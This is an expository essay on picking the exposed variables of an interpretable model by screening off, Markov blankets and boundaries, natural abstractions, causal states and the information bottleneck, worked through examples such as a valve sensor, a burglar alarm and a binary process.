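# Natural abstractions and Markov blankets as a criterion for choosing the variables of an interpretable model

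## What does it mean for exposed variables to screen off future behaviour?

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow well enough to predict and check its results. Machine-learning researchers want such models because the best-performing systems, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs through thousands or millions of internal quantities with no names or obvious meaning. Other fields have the same difficulty. A weather simulation tracks conditions in every cell of a grid, and a chemical plant logs every sensor every second. A person can follow perhaps ten such numbers at once, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

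One proposed rule is to expose a small set of variables that screen off the system's salient future behaviour. This means that once the user knows the values of these variables, the hidden details add nothing to the prediction of that behaviour. The exposed variables are the ones the user can see, and together they form the model's interface. The salient behaviour, or target, is the part of the future that the user wants to predict or control. An operator who worries about a tank overflowing has a different target from an accountant who wants to know the month's output, so the rule will usually lead to different variables for each.

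The word "small" matters here. Exposing every variable would leave nothing hidden and so would satisfy the rule trivially.

### The terms

A random variable X is a quantity, such as the position of a valve, that takes each of its possible values with some probability. Its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

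The mutual information between X and Y is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes it as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average when Z is already known.

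Z screens off X from Y if X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. This means that P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) × P(Y|Z), or equivalently that the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is 0. The phrase comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who proposed in 1956 that when two simultaneous events are correlated, an earlier common cause screens off the correlation (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

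The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far a forecast Q lies from a distribution P. It is only loosely a distance, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, and the value is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows. The mutual information between X and Y is the divergence between the forecast of X that uses Y and the forecast that ignores Y, averaged over the values of Y.

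A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no directed loops. Each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of any complete assignment of values.

The designer wants I(Y;R|C) = 0, where C is the exposed variables, R is everything hidden and Y is the target behaviour.

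Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn nearly this condition into a definition. They call an output Y "conditionally interpretable" given C if I(Y;X_j|C) = 0 for every variable X_j outside C, and they note that such a set C often goes by the name of a Markov blanket. I say "nearly" advisedly

The definition checks the hidden variables one at a time, so it can miss information that they carry only jointly. Suppose that Y records whether two hidden coin tosses match. Either toss alone carries no information about Y, so each passes the check, but together they determine Y. A separate requirement in the same paper, that C keep roughly all the information that the full input has about Y, rules out such cases.

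### A valve and two readings

A valve's state, S, is open or shut with equal probability. A sensor reads the state twice, giving A and later B, and the valve doesn't move between readings. Each reading matches S with probability 0.9, and the two errors are independent. The Bayesian network has two arrows, from S to A and from S to B. The operator wants to predict B.

| Readings (A, B) | If the valve is open | If the valve is shut | Average |
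|---|---|---|---|
| open, open | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| open, shut | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| shut, open | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| shut, shut | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Take first an operator who cannot see the valve. The last column applies, and in it the readings agree with probability 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82. Before looking at A, the operator gives B even odds, an uncertainty of one bit. After looking at A, the operator expects B to match it with probability 0.82, and the remaining uncertainty is

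H(B|A) = −0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.235 + 0.445 = 0.680 bits.

So I(A;B) ≈ 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the same figure, because the 82/18 forecast diverges from the 50/50 forecast by 0.320 bits for either value of A.

If the operator can see that the valve is open, the probability that B will read "open" is 0.9 whether A read "open" or "shut". This is because every entry in the column for an open valve is a product of the separate probabilities: 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9, 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1, and 0.01 is 0.1 × 0.1. The other column works the same way, so I(A;B|S) = 0. A's reading helped predict B's only by giving evidence about the valve's state, so it adds no information once the operator can see the valve.

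Screening off is weaker than certainty. Someone who knows S still has H(B|S) ≈ 0.469 bits of uncertainty about B, because the sensor errs one time in ten and nothing in this system predicts when. Also knowing A would not reduce that uncertainty. If the designer exposes A and hides S, the user loses the I(B;S|A) ≈ 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits about B that S could have supplied. This quantity directly measures how far an interface falls short of screening off B.

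The result also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the sensor sticks, so that B always repeats A. Each reading still matches the valve nine times in ten, but anyone who knows S and A can now predict B perfectly, and I(A;B|S) rises from zero to 0.469 bits. An engineer would still name the valve's state first, but it no longer suffices. The designer has to expose either the old reading or both the valve's state and the sensor's condition.

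### Building a readable model and reading a trained one

A designer can apply the rule before training. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts such as "red" and "round" from its input, then predicts its output from those concepts alone. By construction, the concepts screen off the model's output from its input, because the input can affect the output only through them.

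Barbiero and colleagues explain how screening off makes interpretability easier to check. They call a function interpretable to a user if the user, given a translation of the same inputs, reaches the same result as the function. An exhaustive check has to cover every possible input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of a hundred black-or-white pixels, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts screen off the output from the pixels, the check only has to cover the 1,024 combinations of those concepts.

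Barbiero and colleagues also require a sound translation, in which the model's variable and the user's word pick out the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound, but translating it as *unum* ("one") is not, even if every red object in the first few examples happened to be a numeral one. Without a sound translation, a variable can screen off the output perfectly and still have a misleading label.

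The other use of the rule is for networks that are already trained. Nobody chose the internal variables of such a network, so the interpreter has to find some worth showing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the task as extracting explanatory knowledge from the network rather than merely recording its predictions. The interpreter can test whether variables screen off future behaviour but cannot impose this on the network.

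There is also no guarantee of a single right answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the recoverable structure as dependent on the variations the interpreter can observe or produce and the assumptions they are willing to make. These narrow the candidates to a class of equivalent internal structures, which may include several different lists of concepts. Screening off alone is not enough to choose between those lists. If two numbers u and v screen off the target, so do u + v and u − v, which contain the same information but may be far harder to interpret.

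### The network and the world it models

"The system's future behaviour" is ambiguous when the system is a predictive network, since the user may care about the network's outputs or about the events it predicts. In the valve example, suppose that a network computes a forecast of B from the reading A. A screens off the forecast from everything else, including the valve's true state S, whereas S screens off the actual reading B from A. The right variable to expose is therefore A if the user cares about the forecast and S if the user cares about B itself.

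Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, faced the same choice in a related problem, dividing credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. They compared two versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for doing this. The "interventional" version breaks the correlations between inputs, so only inputs the model uses receive credit. The "observational" version keeps the correlations. In one demonstration, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which they had left out of the model, received no credit under the interventional version but some under the observational one, because it correlates with the inputs the model did use.

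Which version worked better depended on the question. For loans, the researchers trained a model to predict default and let simulated applicants reset up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average value. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far faster, as one would expect when the goal is to explain the bank's model. For genes, they took real expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The drug response was artificial, and Chen and colleagues were ranking inputs, not testing whether a set of variables screens off the rest. Still, the experiments suggest that one list of variables is unlikely to serve both purposes in general.

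The two systems are connected. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that as models learn to generalise, they develop internal structures that compress information about the world, so a person might read a network to learn about its subject. One reason to do this, given in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), is that an AI system may have much better estimates of latent variables than a person does, even when both receive the same observations. A variable is latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it. The paper's example is the shape and distance of objects in view. But a variable read from a network is only as good as the network's model of the world. It may screen off every output of the network and still omit something on which the real future depends.

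### Wentworth's interfaces and "far away"

The natural abstractions version of the idea goes back to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. His post *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* borrows a story from the design writer Don Norman about a refrigerator with two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". Norman could not set the temperatures of the two compartments separately because each control changed both. One control adjusted the machine's only thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

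Wentworth attributes the trouble to a mismatch between the structure of the machine and that of what people want, and he calls whatever translates between them an interface. For a door or a refrigerator, an accurate account of the mechanism may be enough. For contract law, an accurate account would fill a book, which is why people pay lawyers. He suspects that a neural network poses the same problem as the refrigerator, but in a much harder form.

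The refrigerator is also a difficult case for the screening-off rule. If we ignore other influences, the thermostat setting and the division of air together determine both temperatures, so the two controls screen off the behaviour Norman cared about. But they were still the wrong variables to show him, at least under those labels.

Another of his posts, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, part of a 2020 series, addresses how to decide what an interface may omit. According to the post, an abstraction is useful because it keeps the information relevant to things "far away" and discards the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because only the numbers they encode affect what appears on the screen. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat another star as a point with a mass and a position. A driver planning the Los Angeles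 end of a trip from San Francisco needs to know which highway the trip will take and roughly when, but can ignore the San Francisco streets.

Formally, Wentworth starts with many variables and chooses which of them count as near a given variable X. A summary f(X) is good enough if P(far-away variables | f(X)) = P(far-away variables | X). This is screening off, with the summary as the exposed variable and the far-away variables as the target. Distance can be physical, but it can also be time or the number of intermediate variables an influence has to pass through, each of which adds noise that wipes out detail.

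Fixing the target in advance keeps the rule from being trivial to satisfy. Wentworth's *Public Static* gives the example of a street map of New York, which omits potholes and building facades but still answers questions about distance and reachability. If a mapmaker could choose the questions afterwards to suit the map, any map would count as good. The appeal to "far away" is meant to supply the questions independently. Wentworth later conjectured that many kinds of mind would settle on the same summaries, a claim now known as the natural-abstraction hypothesis. His current programme, set out in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is to understand abstraction well enough to search a trained AI's internal concepts for a suitable alignment target.

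A reader of the 2020 post raised a problem with the processor example. In an attack called row hammer, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The stored numbers screen off the underlying charges in ordinary use but not during the attack, when a programmer who can see only the numbers cannot predict which of them will change.

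## How does a Markov blanket identify the variables that are enough?

Row hammer is a problem for the programmer because it affects memory by a route that bypasses the stored numbers. To claim that a set of variables is enough is to claim that no such route remains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this claim precise in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables that screens it off from everything else in the model. A Markov boundary is a blanket that no longer screens off the variable if any member is removed. A designer who wants a small interface is looking for a boundary, though many writers use "blanket" for both.

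### Parents, children and co-parents

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) adapt Pearl's example of a household alarm. A burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when it is silent.

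```
burglar  → movement ← cat
movement → alarm    ← power surge
alarm    → Gloria calls
alarm    → John calls ← tinnitus
```

Suppose we know everything here except whether anything moved. The probability of any complete set of values is a product of eight factors:

The joint probability of the eight variables is P(burglar) × P(cat) × P(surge) × P(tinnitus) × P(movement | burglar, cat) × P(alarm | movement, surge) × P(Gloria | alarm) × P(John | alarm, tinnitus).

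To find the probability of movement, we compare this product with movement set to "yes" and to "no". Six of the factors don't contain movement, so they are the same in both cases and cancel. Besides movement, the other two contain only the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge, so these four variables are a blanket of movement. In a Bayesian network, the burglar and the cat are movement's parents, the alarm is its child, and the surge is the alarm's other parent. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, state more generally that in any Bayesian network, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents form a blanket, though not always a minimal one.

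The surge belongs in the blanket, even though surges have nothing to do with movement, because either could explain the same alarm. Suppose movement and a surge each happen independently on one night in ten, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.19, and when it does, the probability of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that there was a surge, the probability of movement falls back to 0.1, and if we learn that there was none, it rises to 1. A display that omitted the surge would therefore leave its user badly informed about movement.

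A forecaster can't use this blanket as it stands, because it includes consequences. The alarm's blanket contains both telephone calls, which haven't happened yet when someone wants to predict whether the alarm will sound tonight. Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, give a definition that suits forecasting better: the blanket of B in C is the minimal subset of C that makes B and C independent. If B is tonight's alarm and C is everything measurable beforehand, the blanket is movement and the surge. John's tinnitus is excluded too, because it matters only to someone interpreting his call.

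### Cutting a graph in two

Wentworth prefers to draw a blanket as a line across the graph. Each arrow carries the value of the variable at its tail, so the arrows that cross the line carry everything that passes between the two sides. If the line is a loop around movement and the alarm, three arrows enter it, carrying the values of the burglar, the cat and the surge, and two leave it, both carrying the value of the alarm. These are the same four variables as before, so the rule about the children's other parents no longer needs separate justification. More generally, if a line divides a large graph into two parts, the variables at the tails of the crossing arrows screen off the remaining variables on one side from those on the other.

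A reader objected that this seemed empty, because if any line through the graph gives a blanket, then one side is independent of the other except in the ways it isn't. Wentworth largely agreed, but he answered that the claim that a particular list of variables is complete does have content. That claim rules out every other channel between the two sides. In science the graph is usually unknown, so the claim can be false, and testing it gives evidence about the causal structure.

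I think the answer succeeds, but it doesn't limit the blanket's size. A line that crosses ten thousand arrows still gives a valid blanket, but the resulting interface is too large to be useful. The designer has to look for lines that cross few arrows.

For prediction, the natural place to cut is between the present and the future. Each variable gets a separate copy for each moment, with arrows running forward in time. If each moment depends directly only on the one before, every arrow into the future starts in the present, so the present state is a blanket between past and future. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives the usual aphorism that "the future is independent of the past given the present". Pearl and colleagues derive a related result for a chain of trials in which each depends only on its predecessor. Given all the other trials, earlier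 and later, a trial depends only on its two immediate neighbours, so someone filling in a missing trial would need only those two.

The condition about direct dependence is easy to violate by leaving out a variable. Suppose that water takes an hour to travel from a valve to a tank, and that the model contains only the valve's position and the tank's level. An arrow then runs directly from the valve's position an hour ago to the level a moment from now, so the "present state" on the screen isn't a blanket. The designer can fix this by exposing the last hour of valve positions or by adding the water in the pipe to the model.

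### When there is more than one boundary

The intersection property is sufficient for a target to have only one Markov boundary. Let T be the target, and let Y, W and Z be groups of variables. Suppose Y adds no information about T once Z and W are known, and W adds none once Z and Y are known. Under the intersection property, Y and W together then add none once Z is known. In symbols, I(T;Y|Z,W) = 0 and I(T;W|Z,Y) = 0 together imply I(T;Y,W|Z) = 0.

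To see why this gives a unique boundary, suppose that T had two different ones, M₁ and M₂. Given M₁, the variables found only in M₂ add no information about T, and the same holds with M₁ and M₂ swapped. By the intersection property, the variables that M₁ and M₂ share would then form a blanket on their own. That blanket would be smaller than either boundary, but a boundary by definition contains no smaller blanket.

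Pearl and colleagues note that the property holds whenever the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) emphasises that the property doesn't hold in general.

Copied data can give a variable more than one Markov boundary. In a version of the previous section's valve example, the valve's true state is hidden, and the plant's software stores the sensor's first reading in two columns, A₁ and A₂, that always agree. The operator wants to predict the later reading B, and either column provides the 0.320 bits about B that the first reading carries. Once the operator has read one column, the other adds nothing, but dropping both would lose that information. So {A₁} and {A₂} are each a boundary of B. Positivity fails here because the combination "A₁ open,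 A₂ shut" never occurs.

*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that adding slight noise to every variable outside a chosen boundary makes that boundary the only one. If the second column miscopies one reading in a thousand, {A₁} becomes the unique boundary. But its advantage over A₂ is about 0.0014 bits, which an analyst would need thousands of readings to detect, so this kind of uniqueness gives a person no reason to prefer the first column.

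A variable can have more than one Markov boundary even when no measurement is an exact copy of another. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, studied molecular signatures, which are models that predict a disease or its outcome from measurements such as the activity of genes. Different analyses of the same data kept producing different signatures that predicted equally well, and some researchers blamed small samples. Statnikov and Aliferis proved that the gene sets that predict as well as possible and contain no unnecessary gene are exactly the Markov boundaries of the disease variable. They then gave an example with two boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}, in which neither A nor B determines the other and the two sets predict equally well however much data is collected. This can happen when a disease depends only on whether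 gene A is silent, and gene B is silent exactly when A is but otherwise varies partly at random. The levels of the two genes differ, but they carry the same information about the disease.

Their algorithm, TIE*, finds one boundary, deletes some of its variables from the data, searches again, and keeps any new set that predicts just as well. In simulated data with 72 known boundaries, it found all 72. A simpler method, which deletes every variable in the first boundary before searching again, found only one, because all the boundaries had a variable in common. On data generated to mimic real gene measurements, the number of signatures fell at first as the sample grew, as one would expect if small samples were part of the problem, but then levelled off. With 4,500 or more samples, the algorithm still returned between 53 and 279 signatures, even after Statnikov and Aliferis set aside any that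 contained a smaller one.

In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) developed TIE* into a family of algorithms and compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from different fields. They say that distributions with several boundaries are common in practice. Trained networks may be especially likely to produce them. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words or images, and concludes that the intersection property rarely holds for a version of independence suited to embeddings.

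A user who sees only one boundary can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the variables left out. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, give the example of a medical study in which several sets of risk factors predict an event equally well. Reporting one set and calling the rest superfluous would be misleading, because the others are superfluous only to someone who already has the first. They suggest calling a variable "indispensable" if it appears in every solution and "replaceable" if it appears in some but not all. An interface could easily show these labels. The valve's operator would then know that A₂ can replace the first column if that column becomes corrupted.

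The labels don't identify causes. In Statnikov and Aliferis's example with genes A, B and C, A is a cause of the disease and B is only correlated with it, so a user shown {B, C} can predict the disease very well but may not be able to affect it by changing either gene. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* treats the variables common to all boundaries as the most plausible causes, but allows that some of the others may be causes too. In the gene example, A is a cause even though only C is common to all boundaries.

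### Selecting is not inventing

Boundaries of the same target can also differ in size. If a plant logs two switches separately and also logs a single code for their joint position, the code alone and the pair of switches are each a boundary for anything that depends on the switches. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos define their solutions as sets of the smallest possible size, which would favour the code, although it is available only because somebody chose to log it.

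A Markov blanket contains only variables already in the model, so finding one can't produce a new variable that summarizes them. For example, suppose a tank was empty at midnight, and the plant records its inflow and outflow every minute but not its level. To predict an overflow the next midnight, the operator needs to know how much water is in the tank. Each of the day's 2,880 recorded flows affects that amount, so the Markov boundary contains all of them (if future flows don't depend on past ones). A single number, total inflow minus total outflow, would work equally well, but the designer has to add it as a new variable because a procedure that only selects from the recorded variables can't find it.

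### Does the blanket belong to the system or to the model?

So far a blanket has been a property of a model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave it a more ambitious role in his free-energy principle, a framework for describing living things and other systems that maintain themselves. It treats such a system as minimising "variational free energy", which is roughly a measure of how poorly the system's expectations fit what it senses. Friston divides the world into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Researchers have used this scheme to argue about where a mind ends and what makes something alive.

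Bruineberg and colleagues object that the term "Markov blanket" is now used for two different ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for working out which variables matter to an inference. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't support the existence of Friston blankets, which requires further philosophical premises. In an earlier draft, they described this as a confusion of map and territory, and argued that Friston's followers must either keep the original concept, which settles nothing about what minds or organisms are, or add the premises and admit that their conclusions rest mostly on those premises.

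A variable's Markov blanket depends on which other variables the modeller includes, even when the system being modelled stays the same. In the graph above, the alarm and John's tinnitus are a blanket for John's call. Suppose that both neighbours use a telephone line that sometimes fails. If the modeller includes the line, it joins the alarm and the tinnitus in the blanket. If the modeller leaves it out, Gloria's call joins them instead, because it is evidence that the line was working.

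The modeller chooses the variables, and a different choice would have led to a different blanket. Once they are chosen, though, whether Gloria's call improves predictions of John's is a fact about the neighbours and their telephones, and data can settle it. The screening-off rule is therefore a substantive claim that can fail on a real system. Choosing which variables to expose requires no stronger form of realism than this.

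Defenders of the free-energy principle dispute the charge of confusion. In a 2022 commentary, *The empire strikes back*, Friston's collaborator Maxwell Ramstead questioned both the division between the two kinds of blanket and the account of modelling behind it. Later that year, he, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston argued in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* that the principle is itself a scientist's model, which describes physical systems as if they were modelling their surroundings. On that reading, nobody has confused a model with the system it describes. This reply seems to me to protect the mathematics better than the stronger claims about where minds end, since those claims were about the systems themselves.

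*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a clear and durable boundary but is not an agent. A commenter on the post replied that a hammer destroys a rock's blanket, whereas an injured person acts to keep theirs. This adds a criterion beyond having a blanket, which is what the system does to preserve it. Similarly, finding a blanket doesn't show that what lies inside it is worth the attention of an interface's user.

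### Blankets in systems that change

It is also doubtful whether Friston's blankets exist in most systems that change over time. When two things interact only through a third, the third's present state often fails to screen them off from each other. Suppose a fair coin toss makes a corridor hot or cold each minute, and two rooms that open onto it each take the temperature the corridor had a minute earlier. The rooms don't affect each other, and everything they have in common comes from the corridor. But the corridor's present temperature comes from a new toss, so it gives no information about either room, even though the two rooms always match. Given the corridor's present temperature, the rooms therefore still share one bit of information, and only its temperature a minute earlier would screen them off.

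In a 2022 paper, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems with random noise and found that the blanket condition held only for a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that met the principle's requirements lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting expected in a living thing. Sakthivadivel has argued in reply that approximate blankets become common in large systems whose parts have few direct connections. The two results are compatible, since Aguilera's concerns exact blankets in small systems. A designer therefore can't rely on a wiring diagram alone and has to measure the leak, meaning how much the inside and outside still depend on each other once the blanket is known.

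Even where a blanket exists, it may not stay in one place. As a flame travels along a fuse, the material at its edge changes, so no fixed list of particles marks the boundary. Jeff Beck and Ramstead addressed this problem in 2025 in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm takes observations of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment by its current role, such as part of an object's interior or part of its boundary. It also learns rules for how the object as a whole behaves, and it alternates between improving the labels and improving the rules, without needing examples of correct labels.

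Beck and Ramstead tested the method on Newton's cradle (the desk toy in which hanging balls pass on a knock), a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor (a chaotic system of three equations) and a simulated cell, and report that it labelled the components correctly. These are small systems whose parts a person can name in advance, so the labels are easy to check. It remains unclear how to judge the labels on a system nobody understands yet, where an interpreter would most want them.

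Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses blankets to define the boundary of a living thing or an organisation. His 2022 post *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into an interior or "viscera" V, an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and an environment E. With a prime for the next moment, he measures two kinds of leak:

- infiltration, I(V′,A′;E|V,A,P), is the information that reaches the inside without passing through the boundary;
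- exfiltration, I(P′,E′;V|A,P,E), is the information that gets out without passing through it.

Both are zero for a perfect boundary and small for a real one. The conditions concern the next step rather than a single instant, so they hold in the example of the two rooms, where one room is the viscera, the corridor is the passive boundary and the other room is the environment.

Critch's conditions describe where a thing's boundary lies, but a user needs more than that to predict the thing. Zero exfiltration means that someone who can see a company's public actions and its market can't predict the market's next step any better by also seeing inside the company. The inside does matter two steps ahead, because today's private plans shape tomorrow's public actions, which affect the market the day after. A user who keeps observing the boundary can therefore do without a view of the interior, but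 observing it once isn't enough for a long forecast.

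## What is the smallest summary that predicts the behaviour that matters?

The tank's operator could replace 2,880 recorded flows with one number because any two days with the same net inflow leave the same amount of water in the tank. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic, or sufficient summary. If X is everything on record and Y is the target behaviour, a function T(X) is sufficient for Y when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), or equivalently when I(X;Y|T) = 0. T then screens off the target from the full record, as a Markov blanket would, but T doesn't have to be one of the recorded variables.

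A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. This rules out the trivial choice of X itself, unless every record gives a different forecast. We can construct a minimal statistic by placing two records x and x′ in the same group exactly when they give the same forecast, P(Y|x) = P(Y|x′), and reporting only the group. Merging two groups would lose information about Y, and splitting one would keep a detail that doesn't affect the forecast.

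For the tank, all records with the same net inflow form one group. The groups may be larger if the operator only wants to know whether the tank will overflow. If an overflow is impossible at any level below half, all those levels form a single group.

### Causal states

For a process that runs through time, X can be its whole past and Y its whole future. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield (2001) worked out this case in *Computational Mechanics*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for futures of every length. An analyst can build the states in stages, first grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation, then splitting any group whose pasts give different probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. The splitting may never end, since some processes have infinitely many causal states.

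Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no smaller summary predicts as well. Suppose a rival summary matches the causal states at prediction. None of its groups can mix pasts from two causal states, because blending two different forecasts leaves more uncertainty, on average, than keeping them apart. Each of the rival's groups therefore lies inside a single causal state, so anyone who knows the group can work out the causal state. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so the rival is at least as large. If it is exactly as large, it is the same summary under different labels. (The proof ignores pasts that have probability zero.)

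A causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so the user of a display could keep the summary up to date without storing any history.

The word "causal" can mislead, though. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense", namely that one class of pasts is regularly followed by one distribution of futures. Knowing the state isn't enough to predict what would happen if someone interfered with the process.

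### A process that never emits two zeros in a row

One example is a source that emits 0s and 1s. After a 1, it emits either symbol with equal probability, and after a 0, it always emits a 1. Only the last symbol affects the forecast, so the source has two causal states.

| Last symbol | Share of the time | Chance that 0 comes next | Chance that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
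| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The shares follow from the rule. Half of the 1s lead to a 0, and every 0 comes directly after a 1, so there are half as many 0s as 1s. The entropy of the summary is

H = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

The past gives much less information than this about the future. Someone who hasn't seen the last symbol has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Someone who has seen it has one bit of uncertainty two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.667 bits. Seeing the last symbol therefore provides about 0.252 bits of information about the next. Later symbols add nothing to this figure, because once the next symbol is known, the last one has no further influence.

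So a forecaster has to store 0.918 bits to use 0.252. The difference is the uncertainty that an observer who saw only the future would have about the last symbol. If the future begins with a 0, the last symbol must have been a 1. If it begins with a 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the last symbol is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, and later symbols don't help to determine which. The observer's uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit on average. The forecaster still has to store the last symbol, because it changes the odds of what comes next.

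Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*, call this gap the process's "crypticity". *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) compares the example with the Even Process, in which 1s come only in runs of even length. Both processes need 0.918 bits of memory and are equally random from one symbol to the next. But in the Even Process the second observer can count the 1s before the next 0, and an odd count shows that the process was halfway through a pair. The future eventually reveals the state, so the gap is zero and past and future share the full 0.918 bits.

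Measuring how much the past reveals about the future therefore gives a designer only a lower limit on how large a display has to be.

### Trading memory for prediction

An exact summary may be almost as large as the original data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) claims that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. If X takes finitely many values, the grouping method above always produces one, but when nearly every record gives a slightly different forecast, there are almost as many groups as records. A designer who wants a small display then has to accept some loss of information.

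Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, put a price on that loss. They look for the summary T of X, possibly with some randomness in it, that minimises

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term measures how much information T retains about the record, and the second measures how much it carries about the target. The parameter β weights the two, so that one bit of prediction counts as much as β bits of memory. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) shows the best summaries as a curve of prediction against memory, with a slope of 1/β at the point that is optimal for a given β. At β = 10, for example, a small increase in memory improves prediction by a tenth as much.

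When β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty, as *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) explains. The summary T can't contain more information about Y than about X, so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;X), which is never negative, and an empty summary achieves zero. In the process with no double zeros, recording the last symbol keeps 0.918 bits of information about X and provides 0.252 bits about Y, so it beats recording nothing only when β exceeds about 3.65.

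As β grows without limit, prediction takes priority. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) proves that, when X is the past and Y the future, the best summary becomes exactly the set of causal states. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* instead describes T = X, with no compression, as optimal in this limit. Both summaries keep all the information X contains about Y, but the causal states usually need less memory, so they score better at any finite β. Still (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, adds that tighter limits on memory produce a series of increasingly coarse approximations to the causal states. A designer could move through this series and stop at the first summary small enough to read.

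Tishby and colleagues also show how to find the summary. At the optimum, the probability of assigning record x to group t is proportional to

P(t) × 2^(−β D(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t))).

A record tends to join a group whose forecast is close to its own, and a larger β makes the sorting stricter. The algorithm assigns records to groups, recalculates each group's size and forecast, and repeats. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two records' forecasts measures how similar the records are, so nobody has to decide that in advance.

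### When a coarse description predicts itself

So far the summary has differed from the target. Often, though, a person wants to track a coarse quantity and predict its later values, as an economist does with inflation. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when someone can do this without consulting the underlying detail. They compare such a quantity to software, whose results don't depend on the physical details of the chip, as in Wentworth's processor example.

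Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarse version of it. Rosas and colleagues define three conditions:

- Informational closure holds if the past of Z predicts the future of Z as well as the past of X does.
- Causal closure compares two summaries that predict the future of Z, one built from the past of Z and the other from the detailed past of X. It holds if their states match one to one.
- Computational closure holds if merging the causal states of X yields the causal states of Z.

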